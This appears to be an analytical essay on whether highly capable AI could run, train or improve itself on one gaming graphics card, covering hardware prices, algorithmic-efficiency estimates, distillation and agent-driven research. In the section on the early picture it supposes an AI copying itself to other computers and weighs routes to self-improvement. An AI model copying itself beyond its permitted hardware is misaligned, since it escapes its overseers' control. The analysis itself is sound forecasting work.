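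The RTX 5090 has become much more expensive. Epoch AI priced it at under $2,500 in 2025. By September 2026 it cost at least twice that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports that in November the cheapest air-cooled models at Newegg cost at least three times the list price, or about $6,000. Cheaper cards are rising in price too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had jumped 35% in three months. Buyers can use an older card, since a 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits fits on an RTX 4090.

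A gaming PC may be able to run a better model than any that fits on its graphics card. Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in a card's memory, which it admits puts mixtures of experts at a disadvantage. One such mixture, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 180 billion weights but uses only 6 billion for each token. It scored 320 in November, 14 points more than any model that fits on a card. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 97 GB, which would fit in a desktop PC with 128 GB of ordinary memory. It would need to read about 3.2 GB per token, so memory that delivers 90 GB a second would allow up to 28 tokens a second.

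### Which knowledge gets lost?

Two groups have measured how much a weight can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on invented facts, so the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored about 2 bits per weight, even at 8-bit precision. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models on random data, which has no patterns to help a model guess. The amount each model memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight.

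By these figures, a model with 27 billion weights can hold between 7 and 12 GB of knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that even 7 billion weights could store more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The 7 to 12 GB range includes Byrnes's first estimate for the adult brain, 10 GB. His revised limit of 100 GB would take between 220 and 400 billion weights, so if his AI needs that much and stores knowledge no more densely than a language model, it will not fit on a card.

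Morris and colleagues also observed that when a model trained on real text runs out of capacity, it starts to memorise less of individual passages and rely more on general patterns. This would explain why a small model can keep most of a large one's skill but not its rare facts. Knowing grammar or algebra helps with millions of passages, while knowing the founding year of a provincial museum helps with very few.

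Li (2026) tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Some ask for the year an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one piece of their work. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have them stored.

Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in weights raised the score by about 16 percentage points. At that rate, a model with 27 billion weights would score about 31 points lower than one with 2.4 trillion. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number used for each token, so a model that uses few weights per token can still hold as much knowledge as a large one if there is enough memory for all its weights. Letting models reason before answering added only about 2 points on average, and nothing on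 the most obscure questions.

Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Small models improved rapidly at reasoning in this period, but factual recall did not clearly improve among models of the same size. If recall had improved as fast as reasoning is thought to have, scores would have risen by about 15 points a year.

Li's method exaggerates the effect of size to some extent. He graded the questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. But that doesn't obviously explain the lack of progress over time, and Artificial Analysis found the same weakness with a different test, AA-Omniscience. Wrong answers count against a model on this test, and a score below zero means it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, and GPT-5 at its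 medium setting scored −10. Qwen3.5's 397-billion-weight version scored −30, better than the small one but still worse than GPT-5.

### Are small models reliable enough for long tasks?

Small models have kept up better on tasks that involve many steps and tool use. In the April comparison, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index of such tasks, while GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46. Gemma 4 31B completed 36% of a set of difficult command-line tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at its low setting. It also beat GPT-5 by 23% to 18% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, which suggests that better reasoning can sometimes make up for weaker recall.

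The company has since replaced its main index with a harder one, made up mostly of long tasks such as software engineering, office work and scientific research. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 20 on this version, down from 52 because the tests are harder. The page also shows that the score falls to 10 without long reasoning. At its highest setting, the model takes nearly 29 minutes per task, compared with a median of under 16 for similar models.

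Larger models can be faster as well as better. In the November rankings, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21 points more than Qwen3.8 27B on the Progress Index and took 14 minutes per task, compared with 35 for Qwen. DeepSeek has 552 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token, fewer than Qwen's 27 billion. Its advantage depends on hardware with enough memory to store all 552 billion.

None of these scores isolates the effect of task length, but length could matter because errors accumulate. An AI that gets 99% of steps right has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right has about a 90% chance. A difference too small to notice in a short conversation could therefore determine whether an AI can work alone for a day. In practice, a good agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes, but this helps the weaker model only if it is good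 at noticing them.

Long tasks also need more working memory. At the per-token rate Epoch AI assumes, the key-value cache for the 256,000 tokens that Qwen3.8 27B accepts would take more than 200 GB. Alibaba reduces this in its Qwen3.5 models by replacing some standard layers with ones that need less memory. Even so, the cache and the weights have to share the memory of a single card, whereas a data centre can spread them over many cards.

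Benchmark scores may not show how useful a model is in practice. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on tests in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think that changed with the open models of summer 2026, which can do many of the coding and office tasks that companies pay for. The two they name, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, are far too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

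### Could a small model look facts up?

A small AI does not need to remember everything if it can reason well and look things up. Sloan (2026), in *The secret of lightness*, argues that it must be possible to build a "programmatic reasoner" of about 30 billion weights that performs as well as the best current models. He points out that scaling laws describe only transformers, and that nobody knows what other designs or training methods might achieve. He writes that one idea "from one lab or garage" could empty the data centres in a year.

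Sloan offers this as a conviction and has no experiment to support it. Two months later, Qwen3.8 27B came within 8 points of the 60 that the best closed model had scored when he wrote, although the best models had improved by then. The findings on storage also support him, since they suggest that small models mainly lack facts, which can be stored cheaply elsewhere. A disk that costs far less than a graphics card can hold the text of Wikipedia many times over, and a machine with internet access can search the web. Li cites earlier work in which models succeeded by looking up little-known facts that they couldn't recall.

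Looking things up works best when a model can detect gaps in its knowledge. The AA-Omniscience scores suggest that small models often can't, because they give wrong answers when they could decline to answer. For example, a model with high confidence in the wrong founding year is unlikely to search for the right one.

Expertise also involves noticing connections that nobody asked about. Someone who remembers an obscure result may see at once that it solves the problem at hand, but a search engine returns it only to someone who already suspects it is relevant. A small model can partly make up for this by searching widely, but that takes time, and everything it reads fills its working memory. Nobody has shown how much knowledge a reasoner needs in its weights before searching can supply the rest.

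For many tasks the limitation will hardly matter. An AI that writes software can read the documentation and run the program to see whether it works. The limitation matters more in open-ended research, where the useful fact may come from an unexpected field.

### How much of the early picture comes back?

If small models can keep most of a large model's skill, Yudkowsky's early picture was partly right, because a very capable AI could run on one ordinary machine, and the world already has many of those. This would not require Byrnes's undiscovered method, and it could happen perhaps within a year or so of the first such AI. It would also bring back some of the compute overhang, because far more computers can run a 20 GB model than a 600 GB one, including any that an AI managed to copy itself to.

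But the small model would still be a product of large projects. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Qwen3.8 27B as a distilled descendant of Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-weight model, although Alibaba has not disclosed how it trained either model. If the small model was trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, its training took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One RTX 5090 running at its full 8-bit speed would need about ninety years to do that much computation.

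Distillation would not make that possible on a single card. The teacher, the large Qwen model, uses 95 billion weights per token, so it needs about 190 billion FLOP to produce the probabilities for one token of training text. Training the student on that token takes about 162 billion. Running the teacher would therefore take more compute than training the student, and the teacher would not fit on the card. A small group can carry out the last stage, as with s1.1 and its 1,000 examples, but only by starting from a model that a large company has already trained.

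Small models also arrive later than large ones. By the time a capability fits on a gaming graphics card, frontier companies have had it for months, can run far more copies of it, and have usually built something better. This matches Hanson's picture of a small AI with larger rivals, though the delay is fairly short.

The delay also depends on what companies release. Alibaba kept its largest models private until August 2026. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the company now publishes the weights of one, though the published version cannot process images or the longest texts. If the leading developers of open models stopped publishing, owners of gaming cards would wait much longer for the next improvement, though they could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

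## How fast hardware requirements fall, and whether gains reach small machines

Estimates of how quickly AI's hardware requirements are falling range from less than twofold a year to sixtyfold. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Some measure the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability, which matters to anyone who wants to create a powerful AI on a small machine. Others measure the price of running a model at a fixed level of capability, which matters more if someone else has already trained it. Progress at the frontier is a separate matter, because the best models can improve even if the hardware needed for any given capability stays the same.

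### The price of running a given capability

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices that companies charged for language models between April 2024 and October 2025. The researchers multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark to get the cost of the whole test, which is more informative than the price per token because reasoning models write many more tokens. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score, and fitted a curve relating cost to score and date. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

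Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can offer them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of the total fall in cost at a given benchmark score is higher, about 13-fold a year.

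Rates vary widely around these averages. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation or mixtures of experts may have helped the stronger models more. The price of a capability may also fall fastest soon after it appears, in which case extending the highest rates over many years would be a mistake.

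Cheaper chips and stronger competition don't help someone who already owns a machine, and better methods may not give them the full threefold gain. A mixture-of-experts model still needs memory for all its weights, and serving many users at once doesn't help one person using a single card. The lag of a year or less that Epoch AI found between frontier models and those that run on a gaming card is therefore a better guide to small machines than prices are.

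### How fast the frontier moves

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. It uses log-perplexity, another name for the loss that scaling laws describe. Log-perplexity is based on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right token, and lower is better. OpenAI measured it on part of its own code that it had kept out of the training text.

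The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and 17% a year in the later one.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then train on hardware it had not been fully using. On this account, the steep part of the curve partly reflects this backlog, and the rate should drop once OpenAI has worked through it.

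The earlier part of the record fits that account. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was still a far better model, but log-perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan also stresses. The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period, which can shift the scores, and it admits that the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

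Capability tests give a similar but less dramatic result. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress was steady on the fourth, which is based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. Models taking that test get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

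Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these scores whether its new methods would also help a small training run. Answering that question requires evidence about how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of capability.

### Training the same capability with less computation

The best-known estimate is by Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model that relates performance to the number of weights, the amount of training text and the date. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction over the period.

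That figure is mostly of historical interest, since the data stop in 2023 and cover only the first stage of training. Ho himself has described its weaknesses in an essay for Epoch AI. The statistical model assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The critic Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

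Ho and another group of colleagues tried a different approach in December 2025. They assumed that capability depends on training computation in this way:

capability = k × log(computation) + b

The constant k measures how much a developer gains by scaling up, and b measures the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from families of models that differ mainly in size, then used it to calculate b for every other model and see how fast b rose. The rise was equivalent to required computation falling sixfold each year, with estimates from twofold to fiftyfold depending on the family. The range is wide because they had only twelve suitable models, all from Meta's Llama series.

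Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each level of capability on Artificial Analysis' index, he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less computation than any before. The slope of a line fitted to these models shows how fast the requirement fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope was 16-fold a year and his weighted average was close to 60-fold. Scher calls this "catch-up" progress because later developers can copy methods that are known to work and can train on the output of the model they are trying to match.

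A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some level, the next model to reach it will look like a breakthrough in efficiency. When Scher repeated the analysis without either model, the median stayed at 16 and the average dropped only to 44, so the commenter withdrew the objection.

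The more general worry remains, since Scher's slopes for different capability levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. Ho gives an extreme example of how such steep slopes can arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If computation fell fivefold every month, it would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

Scher's best evidence that the average reflects real progress is a comparison of two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training computation. That corresponds to about a fortyfold reduction a year. But the newer model also reasons at length before it answers, so some of the saving in training required more computation in use. After weighing other evidence, Scher guesses that the overall rate is twentyfold a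 year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

### From 38,000 years to one

These rates make a big difference to what a single card could do. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it about 38,000 years. (An RTX 5090 at its much faster 8-bit speed would take about a tenth as long.) If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, the time until one year on the RTX 4090 is enough is:

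years of progress = log(38,000) ÷ log(yearly factor)

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Years of progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | About 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | About 6 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | About 4 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | About 3 |

All of these estimates imply that someone could train a model like the strongest of 2026 on one gaming card by the late 2030s, and perhaps before 2030. The calculation counts only arithmetic, but the model would also have to fit in the card's 24 GB of memory during training. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a very large one.

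Ho has reason to doubt that assumption. His own best guess for the current rate is tenfold a year, which implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. Yet the two models are not very different in design. He thinks the gain came from both better training data and improvements that have their full effect only in large training runs.

### Improvements that need a large training run

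Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate how a larger developer can gain more from the same technique. Using a mixture of experts might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to see how much of the 22,000-fold gain they could account for. They started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The components included the optimiser, which determines how far to adjust each weight, and the method for tracking word order. For each change, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

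Most of the modern components saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including the transformer's own, predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes together, the advantage was only 7.9-fold, so the improvements evidently overlap. They then multiplied this by rough figures from other research for three things they had not tested: 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That raised the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

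Their second set of experiments offered a possible explanation. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million weights, and plotted loss against computation. The transformers' advantage grew as the runs got larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A short calculation shows why the gap grows. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to C^−α for the old design and C^−β for the new one, where C is the amount of computation. The factor by which the new design reduces the computation needed is then:

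saving ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

The saving is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and grows with the size of the training run if β is larger. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. DeepMind's 2022 training recipe, which uses more text for a given number of weights, cut it by another factor of 3.7. Everything else they considered contributed a factor of only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

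This comes within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate, and two inventions account for most of it. However, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curve extends about 100,000 times beyond the data. A small error in either exponent would change the result a lot. An earlier version of the paper, which several commentators quote, extended the curves further and reached a total of more than 20,000.

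If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like a steady stream of better methods was growth in computing power. They imagine a company that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the design. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but does not rise when compared with an ordinary transformer.

### How small is small?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms may be only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

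But an RTX 4090 can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in two minutes. In a year it can perform about a fifth of the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at which the transformer's advantage was several hundredfold, so anyone willing to run a gaming card for months gets a large share of that advantage. The advantage then stops growing, because the card's computing power is fixed and its owner has to wait for new inventions that work at that scale. By contrast, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the computation used for notable models rose about fourfold a year, so the developers of those models gained more from the transformer every year without inventing anything.

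The 38,000-fold reduction is also harder than it appears from the table, because methods that save a great deal of computation at 10²⁶ FLOP may save less at 2.6 × 10²¹. Part of the existing efficiency would then be lost in moving to one card.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the paper to estimate progress with computation held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about three hours on an RTX 4090. The gain is 155-fold rather than 21,400-fold. From 2017 to 2025, the requirement therefore halved about every 13 months, roughly half as fast as the usual estimate. Nearly all of the gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress since then has been much slower.

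Forethought also thinks the paper understates how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixtures of experts as a fixed twofold saving, but two other groups found that the saving grows with computation. One estimated it at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP, and the other at twentyfold at 10²⁰. A gaming card could do runs of about that size, but it would have trouble using the saving because it has too little memory for the extra weights that mixtures of experts require.

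Davidson gives a reason to think that companies' own estimates of their progress are more reliable. Companies probably compare a new method with one from a few months earlier, when training runs were not much smaller, so the growing advantage of old inventions hardly affects the result. This is a good argument that progress at the frontier is real. It is less relevant to small machines, because leading companies care about comparisons between large training runs.

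### A contest to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun provides one measure of progress that avoids extrapolation. Volunteers compete to train a model of about 124 million weights to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, by METR's count, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster.

The contest began in 2024, but its starting recipe was modelled on GPT-2, from 2019, and contestants could begin by adding methods that other people had already published. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the scaling experiments, therefore spreads the gain over seven years. This gives a rate of 1.6-fold a year, compared with more than fivefold if counted from 2024. At 1.6-fold a year, it would take about 22 years before a one-year run on an RTX 4090 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP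 run.

The researcher got nearly the same figure, 1.58, by spreading the 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP over 2012 to 2023. Forethought got a higher rate because it spread the same gain over fewer years.

The contest also shows that some improvements favour small models. The gains were slightly larger in a model with 124 million weights than in one with 1.5 billion, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, says some of the tricks probably would not work in larger models. Leading companies have little reason to look for such tricks, so there may be more of them than the published research suggests.

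### Byrnes's reading

Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He thinks better learning methods have reduced training compute by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the gains from the transformer and from balancing the number of weights against the amount of training text. He allows a factor of 3 for mixtures of experts, 1.5 for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for anything they missed. At 30% a year, it would take about 40 years to bring a 10²⁶ FLOP run down to one year on the card.

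Engineers have also found ways to use each chip more efficiently, but Byrnes argues that these gains are limited. A processor cannot be in use more than 100% of the time, and a weight cannot take up less than one bit. Such work may make an early, carelessly written program twenty times faster, but it can't repeat that gain every few years.

As a check, he compares GPT-2 with Karpathy's nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests one way to account for it:

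6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose these factors to fit the total, so the fit shows only that his account is possible. Byrnes also says he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model. In a reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader put the saving from one new optimiser, Muon, at about twofold, which would use up Byrnes's whole allowance for missing improvements. The reader also described a gain of more than tenfold that involved neither distillation nor synthetic data (text an AI wrote for training).

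Even if Byrnes's figure is several times too low, the true rate would be far below sixtyfold a year. His low figure is compatible with his forecast of a human-level AI that one card can run and perhaps train, because he expects that AI to use a different learning method. He thinks the figure even supports his case. If researchers got close to the best possible efficiency soon after they found the transformer, they might do the same with a brain-like method, and the period of gradual improvement, which Greenblatt expects to be long, would be short. Byrnes acknowledges that one example is weak support for this.

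### What better data adds

The speedrun keeps the training text fixed, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. This omission is serious because better data may have helped small models more than any change in their design.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the computation needed about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

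An RTX 4090 could complete a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day and a half, so this is the most direct evidence of what the owner of a single card has gained. At 1.9-fold a year, the 38,000-fold reduction would take about 17 years. However, the benchmarks are easy, and the rate might differ for abilities that models of this size lack.

The 2019 collection consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 one draws on far more of the web, and its makers used a trained classifier to select text that improves a model. Patel and Han expect this kind of selection to matter most for small models, which have little room to store anything useless. A large model has room to spare and may do better with more text of lower quality. Better data can therefore favour small machines, and anyone can download the public collections.

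People can gain only so much by selecting from a fixed amount of human writing. Further progress may depend on synthetic data, which Patel and Han didn't test. Producing it usually takes a capable model.

### What distillation adds

Distillation can save much more computation at once. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. Such savings help explain why Scher's catch-up rates are so much higher than those in small experiments. They probably don't explain all of the difference, because when Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models in December 2025, they still found that the computation needed fell sixfold each year.

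Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason that the price of running a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. If so, the price will keep falling only as long as someone keeps training better large models.

Compute counts usually leave out the computation used to create the teacher. A small AI with access to a teacher could improve at roughly the catch-up rate, but one working alone would get only the gains seen in small experiments. Even a saving as large as DistilBERT's would reduce the RTX 4090's 38,000 years only to about 1,100.

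## Whether an AI on minimal hardware could improve itself

A small AI without a teacher would have to find better methods itself or wait for people to publish them. Yudkowsky expected his seed AI to find them by rewriting its own code. A language model can't improve itself in quite the same way, because very little of its ability is in its code.

### Rewriting code and retraining weights

Elisson, the seed AI in Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, was meant to rewrite code that it understood, and each change would take effect as soon as the new version started. A language model can also rewrite the software that runs it, for example to produce text faster. But like an optimising compiler run on its own code, the new version is faster and gives the same answers.

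The model's knowledge and skills are in its weights, which nobody can yet read or edit like code. One skill may depend on millions of weights, and each weight may contribute to many skills. Researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to recognisable ideas. They can also change a single fact, such as which city a landmark stands in, by altering weights directly, but they can't write in a new skill by hand. A model with a copy of its own weights would face the same difficulty.

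A model can understand and improve the short program that trains models. Improving that program doesn't change the AI's existing weights, so the AI benefits only if it uses the program to train a successor. With current methods, training a successor as strong as the best models of 2026 would take one RTX 4090 about 38,000 years. An AI running on one or a few graphics cards therefore has to get better results from its existing weights or find a way to train new ones with far less computation.

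### Better tools and instructions

The change that takes the least compute is to the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it instructions and tools, stores its notes and controls when it runs again. A scaffold is ordinary code, so a model can rewrite it without any training.

In 2025 researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own scaffold. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps the working versions as starting points for further changes. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent's score on a set of real software problems had risen from 20% to 50%. The weights of the underlying model did not change during the run.

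Yudkowsky would have recognised this as self-improvement. But the first version had a very basic scaffold, and many of the gains came from adding features that good scaffolds already had, such as better tools for editing files. An agent that starts with a good scaffold has less to gain. Once the scaffold makes full use of the model's knowledge, rewriting it further can't supply knowledge or judgement that the weights lack.

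### Training a small part of the weights

Training every weight in a model takes several times as much memory as running it. LoRA avoids most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues published in 2023, also stores the frozen weights at 4 bits. It can fine-tune a model with 33 billion weights on one 24 GB gaming card in under 12 hours. A card can therefore partly retrain almost any model it can run.

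The model's gains depend on what it trains on. A set of 1,000 worked answers can be enough for a large gain, as it was for the s1.1 model, but a stronger model had written those answers. Training all the weights of an earlier version, s1, took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per card-hour.

An AI working alone has to write its own training examples and tell the good ones from the bad. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so the AI could attempt many problems and train on its successes. Forethought points out that this works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Several studies have found that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

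### Spending longer on each problem

A model can work longer on a problem using only more time and electricity, and doing so doubled Qwen3.8 27B's score on Artificial Analysis' index. The s1 researchers added the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop thinking. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, and then levelled off.

Thinking longer about one problem helps an AI with the next one only if it keeps what it found. It can save notes, or it can train on its best answers until it reaches similar ones quickly. AlphaZero improved by searching for good moves and then training its network to choose them immediately. Go has a clear winner, so the results reliably showed whether a change had helped, but most problems give a much less reliable signal.

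### Agents that improve the training of small models

The remaining route is to invent a more efficient learning method. If the method were good enough, an AI could train a much more capable successor on the hardware it already had. This research can also require little compute, because a researcher can test ideas on tiny models.

Karpathy tried automating it in early 2026 with a system he called autoresearch. He gave an AI coding agent the training program for nanochat and a score to improve. The agent changed the program, trained a small model for no more than five minutes and checked the score. If the score improved, the agent kept the change and built on it. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

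Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand and thought it was well tuned. Schmid reports in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the agent found a missing multiplier, which had made the model spread its attention too widely, and several poorly chosen settings. Together, the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

At an 11% saving every two days, the 38,000-year training run would fit into one year after about 92 savings, or six months of work. But the agent could not repeat its success indefinitely, since a missing multiplier can only be found once. It also did not become better at research, because it was improving a different and much smaller model.

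A larger test suggests that the gains run out quickly. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 AI models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which contestants may change only the optimiser. The company, which rents out computing power and trains open models, ran the agents 153 times without human help. The starting program needed 3,290 training steps to reach the target loss, and the best human entry needed 2,600.

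| Model | Training steps | Share of the gap to the human record | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 | 811 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 | 292 |
| Kimi K3, better scaffold | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 | – |
| Kimi K3, other scaffold | 2,974 | 46% | 5.1 | 713 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 | 963 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, still running | 3,120 | 25% | 1.9 | 312 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,232 | 8% | 3.7 | 489 |

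Fable 5, from Anthropic, saved 280 steps on the first day and only 284 more over the following week. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the most experiments but closed less than half as much of the gap as Fable 5, so persistence didn't make up for a lack of ability. The two results for Kimi K3 show how much a scaffold can matter, although they come from single runs under somewhat different conditions.

Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but had trouble coming up with new ideas. To keep improving, the agents needed new human records to build on. Claude Opus kept stopping, while OpenAI's Codex agent ran continuously but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

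The experiments would fit on modest hardware. The fastest speedrun recipe takes less than a minute and a half on eight H100s, so a single H100 could run it 811 times in about a week. Fable 5 wrote only 1.1 million tokens during its 8.7 days, and an RTX 5090 running a 27-billion-weight model could produce that many in around four hours.

But the agents were large models running in data centres. All the open models in the comparison are far too big for a gaming card, and Qwen3.8 Max, the large relative of the 27-billion-weight model, closed only a quarter of the gap. A model that fits on a card would probably have done worse. The runs show that small machines can host useful AI research, but they include no example of a small AI doing it well.

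### METR's results on optimisation tasks

METR's results from November 2026 show how good the best models have become at work that a computer can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did well on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

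METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also measured how much a better model helps human researchers. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

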